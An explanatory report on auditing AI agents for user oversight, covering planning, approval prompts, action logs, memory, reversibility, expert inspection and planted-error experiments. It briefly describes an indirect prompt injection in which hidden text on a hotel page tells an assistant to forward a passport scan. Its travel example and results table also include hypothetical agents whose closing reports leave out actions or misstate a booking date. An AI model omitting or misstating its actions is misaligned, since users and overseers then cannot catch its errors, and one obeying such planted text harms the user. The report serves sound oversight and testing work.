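# Auditing AI Products for User Oversight, Disclosure of Actions and Recovery from Errors

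## What these audits examine

An audit of an AI product for user oversight checks whether users can tell beforehand what the product will do, change what it is doing, find out afterwards what it did, decide what it remembers about them, and repair its mistakes. Most of the products audited are AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools such as a browser, an email account or a file system to carry out several steps towards a goal. Simpler AI features, such as a button that rewrites a document, raise the same questions on a smaller scale.

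Agents need this kind of scrutiny because they change things outside the conversation. A user can ignore a chatbot's wrong answer, but an agent might act on the same answer and spend the user's money before anyone has read it.

### One trip, five actions

Suppose a user asks an assistant to move a business trip back by a week. The assistant has access to the user's airline and hotel accounts and work email. It cancels the original flight, books another, changes the hotel dates, emails the client the user was going to visit, and stores a note that the user prefers morning departures.

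Consumers can already hand over similar errands to AI agents. Booking.com's agent Lola books trips, concert tickets and restaurants, according to *Lola is Booking.com's new AI travel agent* (Dent, 2026). Some sellers object to such agents. *The Right and Wrong Way to Use AI Agents* (Stoltz, 2026) reports that United Airlines has banned AI agents from booking flights for customers.

A user's request is much vaguer than the actions needed to carry it out. In a review of research on agents, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), Zhu and Cai point out that an instruction such as "handle my travel" leaves open the spending limit, the acceptable airports, whether a non-refundable ticket is allowed and who may see the traveller's identity documents. A booking system needs exact details. Andrew Jordan, chief technology officer of the travel-software company Travelport, told Mills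 (2026), in *Seeking Value*, that an itinerary must have the right city, day and time. The assistant must therefore ask or guess, and much of an audit concerns how users can see and correct its guesses. Jordan also thinks that people demand far more trust once they commit money, and that disruptions such as delayed and rerouted flights are the hardest part of servicing trips with AI. These are his impressions, given in a sponsored interview series without supporting measurements.

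A plan is the product's statement of what it is about to do. An approval prompt is a request to allow or refuse an action before it runs, such as "Pay $240 for the new flight?" A standing permission is a rule set in advance that allows, blocks or escalates a class of actions. For example, a user might allow any free hotel change but insist on seeing every email to someone outside the company. The timing of a prompt matters as much as its wording. Zhu and Cai write that if the agent asks only after it has done something irreversible, the user has been notified but has no control.

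The assistant's work leaves up to three kinds of record. The surrounding software, not the model, writes the action log, which lists executed actions and has five entries for this trip. The trace is the account of steps, reasons and screenshots that the product shows the user during or after the task. The self-report is the model's closing message about what it did. Suppose that message covers the cancelled flight, the new flight and the hotel, but not the email or the stored preference. Omission, the share of logged actions that the self-report does not mention, is then two out of five, or 40%, even if every sentence in the message is true.

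The stored preference belongs to long-term memory, the information about the user that the product keeps and reuses beyond one session. Zhu and Cai distinguish this memory from lasting authority. In the trip example, a note about morning departures may skew next month's booking, but the assistant can make the booking only because it retains the airline login, which still works if the user deletes the note.

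Auditors also sort actions by whether they can be undone. An action is reversible if someone can restore the earlier state exactly, compensable if a further action can only offset its effects, and irreversible if neither is possible. The hotel change is reversible while the hotel still has the old nights at the old price, and compensable after that. The airline may resell the cancelled seat within minutes. The user can then buy a different seat at the current fare but cannot get the original booking back. The email's category depends on its content. A second message can offset a wrong date, but if the first one told the client that a rival customer's meeting took precedence, no later message can make the client forget it.

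The client and the hotel never asked an agent to do anything. Zhu and Cai stress that cancelling a booking or sending a message changes other people's circumstances, and that those people need their own way to find out what happened and contest it.

From the trip an auditor can draw six lines of questioning:

- Planning: could the user tell, before the first cancellation, that the client would receive an email?
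- Steering: could the user stop the assistant halfway, or tell it to leave the hotel alone, and did any approval prompt come early enough to matter?
- Disclosure: did the user learn of all five actions afterwards?
- Memory: can the user find the note about morning departures, correct it and delete it?
- Reversal: which of the five actions can the user take back, for how long and at what cost?
- Explanation: do the assistant's stated reasons help the user notice a bad choice, such as a flight that lands after the meeting starts?

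### Benchmarks, security tests and usability tests

A capability benchmark measures whether the task succeeded. τ-bench, which Zhu and Cai describe, is close to the trip example. Agents deal with users and software tools in retail and airline scenarios, and the evaluator checks whether the final state of the database satisfies the policies for the task. WebArena and OSWorld apply the same idea to websites and desktop applications. Checking the end state prevents a model's fluent account from being mistaken for success. τ-bench also tests consistency. If an agent succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, it succeeds *k* times in a row with probability *p*<sup>*k*</sup>, so an agent that gets 90% of trips right will get five in a row right only 59% of the time.

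The end state does not show what the user experienced. A check of the airline's database would pass the moved trip even if the user never heard about the email. In *Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) note that agents' scores on the OSWorld benchmark have risen from 12% at its introduction to 72.6%, just above the human baseline of 72.4%. They also cite a finding that human project maintainers would reject about half of the agent-written patches that pass a coding benchmark. They conclude that evaluators should not judge agents on autonomous task capability alone.

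Security tests involve an attacker. For example, the hotel's web page might contain hidden text that instructs the assistant to forward the user's passport scan, an attack known as indirect prompt injection. AgentDojo, a test environment for such attacks, measures how well defences hold while the agent still has useful work to do. The results are relevant to oversight because a tight standing permission limits what a hijacked agent can do. Oversight audits also examine errors that occur without an attacker, such as the assistant misreading the dates.

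These audits most resemble ordinary usability tests, in which researchers watch people use a product and record whether they finish, how long they take and where they get stuck. With an agent, a smooth session can be a bad sign, because users who approve everything without reading finish first. Auditors can address this with a planted error, a known fault that they put into a test task, such as having the assistant book the right day in the wrong month. They then check whether the product discloses the error or the user catches it. They are looking for effective oversight, which means that the user finds and resolves a real error, rather than just feeling careful or looking busy. Zhu and Cai likewise want evaluators to measure detection, the quality of the intervention, time, mental load and the outcome of recovery, and to give no credit just for having an approval button.

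### Origins in the study of automation

The worry that people supervise machines poorly is much older than language models. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described process plants and flight decks where designers installed automatic control because it did the job better than the operator, then asked the operator to check that it was working. Vigilance studies going back to 1950 had found that even highly motivated people cannot sustain attention for more than about half an hour when little is happening. Requiring operators to keep a written log did not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge concluded that automatic systems "should fail obviously" and that the operator must know which tasks the computer is handling, and how. Following this work, the audits do not count human monitoring as a safeguard until someone has tested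 it. The work also gives reason to doubt that rising benchmark scores will make oversight easier, because supervisors look for failures less as failures become rarer.

In *Improving a human-computer dialogue*, Molich and Nielsen (1990) describe a contest they ran in a Danish computer magazine, using a deliberately flawed telephone-directory program. The 77 entrants, many of them professional designers and programmers, found on average 11.2 of the program's 30 problems. Existing guideline collections ran to around a thousand rules and intimidated developers, as the same pair wrote in *Heuristic evaluation of user interfaces* (1990), so they proposed nine principles instead. Having experts inspect an interface against a short list like this is called heuristic evaluation. The audits took two of the nine in particular: keeping the user informed about what is going on, and providing clearly marked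 exits for people who have chosen something by mistake. Nielsen Norman Group's *Jakob's Ten Usability Heuristics* uses their later, better-known names, "visibility of system status" and "user control and freedom". Cohoon (2026), a user-experience researcher at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, applies the 1990 principles to AI tools and finds them in the stop button, in version control and in the comparison of old and new code that a programmer sees before accepting an agent's change.

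Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, dealt with software that acts on a guess about what the user wants. The test case was LookOut, a distant ancestor of the travel assistant, which read an incoming email, estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something, and then did nothing, asked, or went ahead and filled in the appointment. The choice between acting and holding back rests on expected value. Let *h* be the harm of acting when the user did not want it, compared with doing nothing, and let *m* be the loss from doing nothing when the user did want it. Acting has the higher expected value once the probability that the user wants the action exceeds

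*p*\* = *h* / (*h* + *m*).

In an invented example for the trip, *m* is 0.4 throughout. If *h* is 0.1 for a hotel change that the user can reverse free of charge, the assistant should go ahead when it is more than 20% sure. If *h* is 0.9 for a non-refundable flight, the threshold rises to 69%. The audits use Horvitz's expectation that an agent should ask when it is unsure, be easy to stop and limit the harm from its wrong guesses.

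*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) offers a framework for deciding which functions to automate and how far. It distinguishes gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting, and treats the level of automation as a separate choice for each. An assistant could therefore search fares entirely on its own and still leave the purchase to the user. Auditors took from this model the habit of examining control function by function, because a single grade for "autonomy" would hide differences between functions.

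The last subject was trust, which Lee and See defined in *Trust in automation* (2004) as the attitude that an agent will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. They also examined how well that attitude matches what the automation can do. Trust can exceed the system's capabilities, as when the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in after a navigation fault and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. It can also fall short of them, as when some paper-mill operators rejected automatic controllers that could have helped. Trust should also be specific to the task, since a traveller may have good reason to rely on the assistant for flights but not for tactful emails. The audits adopted this goal of calibrated trust, which they measure by whether people rely on the product more when it is reliable at the task at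 hand and less when it isn't.

### Three views of how to audit

Auditors can use this inheritance, which is also present in the 2019 guidelines for human-AI interaction, to decide what to look for, but there are three views on what evidence should count. In the first, trained evaluators use the product and judge it against a list of design principles. They can repeat this with every release, and they will spot a missing stop button without recruiting users. The second view is that only an experiment will do, because a control can be clearly visible without changing what people notice. Its supporters plant errors and count how many the product discloses and how many the users catch. Supporters of the third view want the law to set minimum requirements and someone other than the vendor to check that products meet them, since a company that designs, runs and publishes its own audit can choose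 what to leave out.

Which view is right depends largely on six factual questions. Does showing users a plan help them steer the product better, or do they skim it and agree? How reliable is the product's own account of what it did? Do approval prompts give people control, or do people just learn to click yes? Does an undo button restore the earlier state? Only testing can establish this. Can users see, correct and delete what the product stores, including its inferences about them? And at what point does more explanation stop helping people catch errors and start to reassure them instead?

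## The case for expert inspection against design principles

Supporters of expert inspection argue first that it is quick and needs few resources. Vendors change AI products often, so an audit that needs recruited users, a laboratory and the vendor's help may describe a version that no longer exists. An inspector needs only an account and a list of principles, not access to the model. They can ask the travel assistant to move a trip, press stop after the first cancellation, and perhaps discover within an hour that the button closes the chat while the assistant keeps changing bookings. The inspector can find this fault without waiting for a user to lose a flight.

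Inspection can also come early, since evaluators can judge a design that exists only on paper. The field study in *Problem Prioritization in Usability Evaluation* found that even in a project open to feedback, the influence of evaluations depended heavily on doing them early, and that fixing the problems cost more than finding them.

The realistic alternative to expert inspection is often no evaluation at all. When Nielsen and Molich proposed heuristic evaluation in 1990, they cited a survey of Danish companies with software projects. Only 6% of the companies asked users to think aloud while trying a product, and none used any other empirical or formal method.

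### How a heuristic evaluation works

Nielsen, in *How to Conduct a Heuristic Evaluation*, sets out the procedure. For the travel assistant it would go roughly as follows.

1. The auditors choose tasks. If a product needs specialist knowledge, Nielsen suggests a scenario that lists the steps a real user would take. For an agent, the scenario should include at least one action that is hard to take back and one point where a user might plausibly change their mind.
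2. Each evaluator inspects the product alone, usually for one or two hours. They go through it at least twice, first to learn how the whole interaction runs and then to compare individual elements with the principles. An observer may help an evaluator who gets stuck, but only after the evaluator has commented on the difficulty. The evaluators do not discuss the product until all of them have finished, so that they don't steer each other towards the same problems.
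3. The evaluators record each problem separately and name the principle it violates. "The confirmation screen is bad" is not a finding. "The confirmation screen gives the new fare but leaves out the cancellation fee" is. With an agent it is wise to keep screenshots and the action log too, because the same request may go differently the next time.
4. They rate severity from 0 (not a problem) to 4 (a catastrophe that the developers must fix before release). Princeton University's *Heuristic Evaluation Handout* lists three considerations: how often the problem occurs, how hard it is to overcome, and whether it keeps bothering users once they know about it. A closing message that leaves out the email to the client would rate highly, because users cannot learn to work around something they never hear of.
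5. Someone merges the lists and removes duplicates. Nielsen also recommends a meeting with the designers to discuss fixes and to mention what works well, since the lists contain only faults.

### Why three to five evaluators

A single evaluator usually misses most of the problems, as the Danish magazine contest showed. In three other experiments by Nielsen and Molich, individuals found on average 51%, 26% and 20% of the known problems. Some weak evaluators found problems that the best had overlooked, and people who did well on one telephone system did not reliably do well on a similar one. A company therefore cannot rely on one inspector, even its best.

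If one evaluator finds a share *λ* of the *N* problems in an interface, then *i* evaluators working independently should together find

*found*(*i*) = *N* (1 − (1 − *λ*)<sup>*i*</sup>).

Nielsen gives an average *λ* of 34% over six case studies. At that rate, one evaluator finds 34% of the problems, three find 71%, five find 87% and ten find 98%. In Nielsen's sample project, fixed costs are $4,000, each evaluator costs $600 and each problem found is worth $15,000. The return per dollar is highest with four evaluators, when the inspection costs $6,400 in total and finds problems worth $395,000. Nielsen recommends more evaluators where usability is critical, which would cover an agent that spends users' money.

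The formula is somewhat optimistic because it treats all problems as equally easy to find. In *Finding Usability Problems Through Heuristic Evaluation*, Nielsen (1992) had 19 usability specialists inspect a telephone banking dialogue. Each found 41% of the problems on average. From that average, the formula predicts that three specialists would find 79% of the problems and five would find 93%, but three actually found 74% and five found 87%.

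In the same study, computer science students with no usability training each found 22% of the problems on average, while usability specialists who also knew telephone systems found 60%. Two or three of these specialists together found between 81% and 90%, while five students together found only 51%. An audit of an agent should therefore include people who know how agents fail as well as people who know interfaces.

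Nielsen's data also support the claim that inspection finds serious problems. Across six systems, three evaluators found 71% of the major problems and 59% of the minor ones. The lists still contained about twice as many minor problems because interfaces have more of them, so the findings need careful severity ratings.

### From general guidelines to generative AI

The principles of 1990 suited software that behaves the same way every time, as AI products often don't. For *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (2019), Amershi, Weld and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, collected 168 recommendations from industry, research papers and the press. They grouped these into 35 concepts, kept 20, and settled on 18 guidelines after trying them on 13 products and features. Several guidelines concern oversight. Designers should make clear why the system did what it did, make its errors easy to correct,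 tell users how their actions will affect its later behaviour, and give them overall control of what it monitors.

The team then asked 49 practitioners to look for examples of each guideline in 20 popular products, including email filters, route planners and voice assistants. They looked for good examples as well as violations because the purpose was to test the guidelines. After the researchers cleaned the data, 785 examples remained: 313 in which the product followed a guideline, 277 violations, 89 neutral cases and 106 judgments that the guideline did not apply. The guideline about explaining why the system acted drew some of the most violations. In 56 cases practitioners mistook one guideline for another, so the researchers reworded nine guidelines, and a panel of 11 further experts preferred the new wording for eight.

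These tests showed that practitioners can understand the guidelines and apply them to many kinds of product, but not that people catch more errors when a product follows them. Some participants found it hard to judge in a single session whether a product adapts cautiously over time. The researchers deliberately left out anything an inspector could not see in the interface, including Horvitz's rule about weighing the costs and benefits of acting.

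Weisz, He and colleagues (2024), in *Design Principles for Generative AI Applications*, followed the same approach at IBM for systems that produce text, images or code. They thought the advice to "make clear what the system can do" is hard to follow when a model can do things its makers did not foresee. Their six principles, each with four strategies, cover responsible design, users' mental models, appropriate trust and reliance, varied outputs, co-creation and imperfection. The strategies most relevant to oversight are making uncertainty visible and adding friction at key decisions, so that users stop to think before they accept an output.

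Eighteen practitioners tried these principles on nine applications, including ChatGPT, GitHub Copilot and Midjourney, with two people evaluating each. The researchers hid the strategies at first so that evaluators would gather their own examples. They also left out strategies about the design process, such as monitoring for harm to users, because nobody inspecting a product from outside can see how the company developed it.

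### Nine agents and 14 principles

Neither set was written for agents that act on a user's behalf over long periods. Zhu and colleagues therefore searched the ACM Digital Library, a large archive of computing research, in April 2026 for work published since 2019 on agent design and how people interact with agents. They screened 211 papers and kept 106, after excluding those that lacked human users, evidence or direct interaction with an agent. Four of the researchers coded the papers, and the team drew 15 candidate principles from them. They dropped one because it concerned the design process, which left 14.

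| Stage | Principles, in brief |
|---|---|
| At the start | Set accurate expectations; fit human likeness to the task; establish what kind of relationship this is, such as assistant or companion |
| During interaction | Negotiate shared control; make intent transparent; use appropriate social cues; time unprompted interventions carefully |
| Over time | Adapt to the user's current state; remember goals and values; prevent unhealthy dependency; behave consistently |
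| When things go wrong | Share the work of repair; match recovery to the type of failure; explain the error and acknowledge it |

The research behind these principles is uneven. "Share the work of repair" comes mainly from one study of chatbots that misunderstood a user's phrasing, in which users preferred that both sides adapt. Recovering a cancelled flight is a quite different problem. Many of the studies also used scripted agents that predate language models. Zhu and colleagues reply that the principles reflect the relationship between person and agent, whatever the technology. This is plausible for setting expectations and sharing control, but less so for repair, because the difference between a mistaken purchase and a misunderstood sentence is not only technological.

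Three evaluators then applied the principles to nine deployed products: ChatGPT, Claude Chat, Claude Code, Claude Design, the general-purpose agent Manus, the mental-health agent Ash, the personal-finance assistant Pine AI, the research tool Consensus and the companion platform Character.ai. The paper names no model versions. The evaluators spent about an hour and a half on each product, first as new users and then as returning users who looked at adaptation, initiative and errors. For each principle, they decided whether it applied, noted examples, and rated the product from −2 (violated) to +2 (followed).

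ChatGPT scored highest, averaging +1.14, followed by Claude Chat at +0.64 and Claude Code at +0.43. The lowest were Character.ai at −0.36, Consensus at −0.31, Pine AI at −0.25 and Ash at −0.20, with Manus and Claude Design in between. The products most consistently followed the principles for the interaction itself. They did worst on the principles for use over time, averaging −1.22 for preventing unhealthy dependency and −0.50 for remembering the user's goals and values. They also scored poorly on establishing the relationship at the start, at −0.67. Zhu and colleagues are particularly worried that products for emotionally sensitive or high-stakes uses had the lowest scores.

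The broad pattern is more believable than the ranking. Each cell in the published grid is one evaluator's rating, although the usual reason for employing three evaluators is that a single evaluator misses so much. For a product rated on all 14 principles, a one-point change on one principle moves the average by 0.07. The gap between Character.ai and Ash is 0.16, so a second evaluator who disagreed slightly on two principles could close it. The dependency score is more reliable because it averages nine products and is far below zero. But an hour and a half is a short time to judge how an agent behaves over months.

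An auditor should not read the averages as oversight scores either, because a product can gain points for its social cues or suitably human voice, and none of the 14 principles requires a complete account of executed actions or a working undo button. Zhu and colleagues do explain how to test "shared control", by checking whether users can inspect, interrupt, override or redirect what the agent does. An oversight audit needs that level of detail throughout.

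### The Decision Node Audit

An inspector who sees only the screen may not know where the agent is guessing. In *Identifying Necessary Transparency Moments In Agentic AI (Part 1)* (April 2026), Yocco, a user-experience researcher at the software company ServiceNow, proposed a way to find out. Designers, managers, engineers and a subject expert together draw every step from the user's first action to the result. They mark each step where the system chooses between options without an exact match, and the engineers explain what it compares and how confident it must be. The team then writes a plain message for the steps that users need to know about.

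Yocco describes an agent that showed a progress bar reading "Reviewing contracts" while it worked. The team found that the agent compared liability terms with company rules and had to decide whether a 90% match was good enough. They replaced the vague message with one telling users that the liability clause differed from the standard template. In another case, an insurer's software logged more than 50 events for each claim. Its designers showed customers only the work on the damage photos, the police report and the policy's coverage, and hid events such as server checks.

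For the travel assistant, the team would mark the choice of flight, the decision to email the client, and the assumption, based on one early booking, that the user has a lasting preference for mornings. They should also mark consequential steps that involve no guess. For example, cancelling the old flight may follow automatically from booking the new one.

Yocco then sorts the decisions by impact and reversibility:

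| | Reversible | Irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Low impact | Act automatically and leave a brief notice or log entry (renaming a file) | "Confirm", with a simple undo option (archiving an email) |
| High impact | Notify the user and keep a trail for review (sending a draft to a client) | Show the intended action and get explicit permission (deleting a server) |

Two of the table's four cells contain mistakes. An undo option cannot help with an irreversible action, and "confirm" suggests asking the user beforehand, while undo comes afterwards. Archiving an email is also in the wrong column, since ordinary email programs let users move an archived message back. The other cell is more dangerous because it treats sending a draft to a client as reversible. The travel assistant's email would therefore go out before the user heard about it, even if no second message could correct it. Yocco's text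 is sounder than the table because it reserves automatic action with an undo button for cases such as moving a sales lead to another list. An auditor can keep the two questions about impact and reversibility, but should treat an action as irreversible until someone has reversed it.

Yocco checks the team's map with the "Wait, Why?" test. A user watches the agent work and thinks aloud, and the researcher notes the time of every question, such as "Is it stuck?" In a test of a healthcare scheduling assistant, the screen did not change for four seconds, and participants kept asking whose calendar the agent was checking. The designers divided the wait between two messages, one about the user's calendar and one about the provider's.

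The test is cheap and finds moments that confuse users, but it misses errors they don't notice, because users don't ask "wait, why?" about a wrong date that looks right. Yocco also judges success largely by whether users feel less anxious and more confident, and reports these improvements without figures. A message about checking the police report would reassure a customer just as much if the agent had misread the report.

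### Language models as evaluators

If inspection needs only a list of principles and a view of the interface, a language model might do some of it. In *Synthetic Heuristic Evaluation*, Zhong, McDonald and Hsieh (2025) gave GPT-4 screenshots from a rental app and a language-learning app and asked it to apply Nielsen's ten heuristics. Given a short prompt, GPT-4 mostly praised the apps. When they asked for specific problems with a reason and severity rating for each, it found 73% of the known problems in one app and 77% in the other. Teams of five experienced freelancers found 57% and 63%. The list of known problems included GPT-4's own valid findings, which lowers the experts' share somewhat.

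The model also raised many false alarms. Of the 279 distinct issues it reported across both apps, the researchers judged 95 (34%) not to be problems, compared with 9 of the experts' 156 (6%). For example, GPT-4 reported an issue with the phone's own Wi-Fi symbol.

GPT-4 missed more problems than the experts did in two areas that matter for oversight. It found 11 of the 19 problems under "user control and freedom", where the experts found 15, and 6 of the 13 problems that involved more than one screen, where the experts found 11. Many faults in agents involve more than one screen, such as a plan on one screen that does not match the summary on another. These numbers are small and come from two ordinary apps, and GPT-4 has long since been replaced, as have the Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet models that Zhong and colleagues also tried. Newer models can operate an app themselves instead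 of looking at screenshots, which may help with both weaknesses.

Other researchers give models a supporting role. In *Investigating Multimodal Large Language Models to Support Usability Evaluation*, Lubos, Felfernig and colleagues (2025) have models rank usability problems by severity. In *Catching UX Flaws in Code*, Platt and Luchs (2025) ran GPT-4o three times on each of 30 websites to see how consistent its judgments were, with the aim of catching faults during development. For now, an audit team can sensibly use a model as an extra evaluator, with a person checking its findings, and keep people in charge of inspecting the stop button and undo function.

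### Controls that exist but fail

The main objection to inspection is that a control can be present but not work, or work but go unused. For example, a delete button on a tidy settings page may leave the stored preference in place, and users may dismiss a clear approval prompt in half a second.

Inspection can catch controls that don't work, because a competent inspector operates them. They press stop halfway through a task, check the hotel account afterwards, and start a new session to see whether the deleted preference returns. Nielsen found that missing elements were much harder to spot than other problems in paper designs, but no harder in running systems, probably because evaluators of a running system get stuck when something they need isn't there. Failures are harder to inspect, since an agent may behave perfectly during the inspection. Zhu and colleagues could judge whether recovery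 suited the type of failure in only four of their nine products, which they attributed to the difficulty of observing failures without contriving them. Inspectors who want to assess recovery will have to cause some errors themselves.

Expert inspections reveal less about controls that people ignore, because evaluators know they are looking for faults and so read the prompt that a hurried traveller would not. Nielsen's results also give some reason for caution about the two older principles that oversight audits rely on most, feedback and clearly marked exits. Three evaluators found 77% of the problems with feedback but only 40% of those with exits, the lowest figure for any of the nine principles. The figure for exits is rough because only nine of the 211 problems concerned them. Nielsen advised running user tests aimed at the places where people get stuck.

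Nielsen and Molich treated inspection as one method among several. They recommended using three to five evaluators and spending any remaining money on other methods, such as having users think aloud. They had not tested with users whether the problems they listed caused real trouble. Inspection therefore gives much better grounds for failing a product than for passing one. If several evaluators search an assistant and find no way to delete a stored preference, its users are unlikely to find one either, but evaluators who find a clear approval prompt still don't know whether anyone will read it.

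## The case for planted errors and user experiments

Experimenters want an audit to establish whether a product works as its interface indicates and whether users catch its errors. They think only a test can show either. A stop button might work nine times and fail the tenth, and a user might look straight at a wrong date and approve it.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested a coding tool that would probably have passed an expert inspection. Users could reopen the task description at any time, read and edit the agent's code, run it on their own examples and question the agent about it. The instructions warned that the automatic checks covered only basic functions. When the researchers planted an error that those checks missed, users still handed in faulty code in 43 of 71 cases.

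Many companies rely on people to catch what agents get wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems in which 74% relied primarily on human evaluation. But Green (2021) argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that people overseeing algorithms often discount accurate recommendations and rely on inaccurate ones.

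### How to run a planted-error test

The auditors begin with a task whose right outcome they know. For the travel assistant, they might set up test accounts with an airline and a hotel and ask it to move a trip from 10 March to 17 March. Before anyone runs the task, the auditors write down what the accounts should contain afterwards and what should stay the same, such as the number of guests.

They also need the action log and, ideally, the hotel's and airline's records. Zhu and Cai call success verifiable only if someone can check it with evidence outside the model's account.

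Auditors plant the error in different places depending on whose behaviour they are testing. To test the product, they change its environment. For example, the hotel's test site might confirm the new dates but save the old ones, and the auditors then check whether the assistant notices and tells the user. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) suggests asking an agent to summarise a file that the tester has deleted. To test memory, auditors can plant a fact in a test account, delete it and check whether it reappears in later sessions.

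To test whether users catch errors, the auditors control the assistant's output so that every participant meets the same error at the same point, such as a hotel room booked for the wrong date. Some runs should contain no error, because otherwise a participant who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

The auditors should repeat both kinds of test and record more than the model's name. Zhu and Cai treat an agent as a combination of the model, the software around it, the environment and whoever delegates the task. They point to a coding agent whose results depended heavily on the commands and feedback that its software gave the model.

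For each run, the auditors then compare what happened, what the product reported and what the user did. Suppose the user asked for 17 March:

| Hotel's records | Assistant's self-report | User's response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 March | "Moved to 17 March" | Accepts | Correct run, rightly accepted |
| 17 March | "Moved to 17 March" | Objects | False alarm |
| 17 April | "Moved to 17 April" | Corrects the date | Accurate report, error caught |
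| 17 April | "Moved to 17 March" | Checks the hotel account and corrects the date | Inaccurate report, error caught anyway |
| 17 April | "Moved to 17 March" | Accepts | Inaccurate report, error missed |

The hotel's records look the same in all three faulty runs when the assistant finishes, but only one run leaves the user with a room in the wrong month.

### Hits, false alarms and clean records

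The hit rate is the share of faulty runs that users flag, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct runs that they flag. Suppose 40 people see a faulty booking and another 40 see a correct one. If 24 people flag the faulty booking and 4 flag the correct one, the hit rate is 60% and the false-alarm rate is 10%.

Auditors need both figures because a change to the interface might raise the hit rate just by making users suspicious of everything. Signal detection theory separates suspicion from the ability to tell good runs from bad. If *H* is the hit rate, *F* is the false-alarm rate and *z* is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, then

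sensitivity: *d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

criterion: *c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)].

A higher *d*′ means people are better at telling faulty runs from correct ones, and a higher *c* means they want more evidence before they object. In the example, *d*′ is about 1.5 and *c* about 0.5. If a warning banner raised the hit rate to 80% and the false-alarm rate to 24%, *d*′ would still be about 1.5. Users would object more readily but be no better at telling which bookings were wrong.

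In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026), 86 programmers judged assertions, which are lines of code that state what must be true of a program's result. They accepted 74% of the correct assertions but caught only 49% of the faulty ones, and rated their confidence at about 4 out of 5 in both cases. Their *d*′, a measure of how well they told correct assertions from faulty ones, was only about 0.6, where 0 is chance. The assertions came from GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, which are long out of date, but that may matter less because the researchers chose which faulty ones to show.

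*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) splits its results by whether the AI was right, showing a difference that a single accuracy score would have hidden. Seeing the model's top answers raised people's accuracy on questions the model had answered correctly, but led to no meaningful gain on questions it had got wrong.

How often an objection is justified also depends on how common errors are. Suppose users have a hit rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, and 20 of every 1,000 real bookings are faulty. Users would catch 12 of the faulty bookings but also object to 98 correct ones, so only about one objection in nine would be justified. Users may well stop checking if they repeatedly find nothing wrong.

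For the product's own failures, auditors need to know how much a clean record proves. If each run fails independently with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The upper limit on the failure rate, at 95% confidence, is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup> ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost −3. If the stop button works in all 30 trials, it could still fail about 10% of the time. Lowering that limit to 1% takes 300 trials without a failure, and lowering it to 0.1% takes 3,000. The limit applies only to the version and the kind of task that the auditors tested. They also learn less from thirty trials on the same hotel site than from thirty on different sites, because one quirk of that site could affect every trial.

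### What 36 programmers missed

Dissanayake and colleagues began by interviewing 12 regular users of generative AI, including students and professionals. The interviewees checked less when they were in a hurry, when little was at stake or when the AI had done well for a while. Some did this deliberately, while others noticed only afterwards, like the person who discovered that an AI had cited an article that did not exist. They also described long sessions in which they kept approving actions and asking for fixes without thinking about the content.

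Being busy with an agent was clearly not the same as checking its work, so the researchers separated three things:

- **Perceived oversight** is how carefully and successfully people think they checked. Participants rated their thoroughness and confidence from 1 to 5.
- **Behavioural oversight** is what people visibly do to get evidence beyond the agent's first answer, such as reading the code, returning to the requirements or running tests.
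- **Effective oversight** is whether they find and fix the planted error.

In the experiment, 36 people with at least basic Python skills each used an agent to write six short functions, in two rounds of three. Each round included one correct solution, one with a silent error that passed the automatic checks, and one with a visible failure that a comment pointed out. One silent error was a billing function that ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Participants could move on only after the checks passed, so they could hardly overlook a visible failure.

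They fixed the silent error in 28 of 71 tasks (39%). In 34 of the 43 tasks where they didn't fix it, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5. Average confidence in the first round was 4.30 when they fixed the error and 4.12 when they didn't, so an auditor would have learned very little by asking users how sure they were. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, likewise found that a new trace display helped people find errors faster and with more confidence, but didn't make them meaningfully more accurate.

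The participants' actions show where the checking broke down:

| Step reached | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the compulsory checks | 65 (92%) |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 (56%) |
| Produced a result that exposed the error | 35 (49%) |
| Recognised the error | 30 (42%) |
| Fixed it | 26 (37%) |

Participants fixed two more errors in other ways. In 23 tasks their checks were generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. In five tasks they saw a result that exposed the error but did not understand what it meant. An auditor who counted only activity would have concluded that people were checking almost all the time.

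Time on task and self-rated thoroughness, both inexpensive to measure, differed between caught and missed errors. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. The sixteen people who caught one silent error and missed the other rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough, on average, on the task where they caught it. Eye-tracking and heart-rate data did not reliably distinguish the outcomes, so auditors can do without the smart glasses that these participants wore.

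The 39% figure depends heavily on which errors the researchers chose. Participants fixed the billing error 75% of the time, but only 8% fixed a timetable function that merged back-to-back classes. Their success rate also rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after they had seen their first results. One participant said those results suggested "a trap in the questions". Ordinary users have no such hint, so the first-round figure is the better guide to everyday use. The researchers do not report how often participants flagged correct code as wrong, so it is unclear whether participants also became more suspicious of good solutions.

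Visible failures may make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent errors that came straight after a visible failure, and only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the lower figure, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive.

### Watching people use consumer agents

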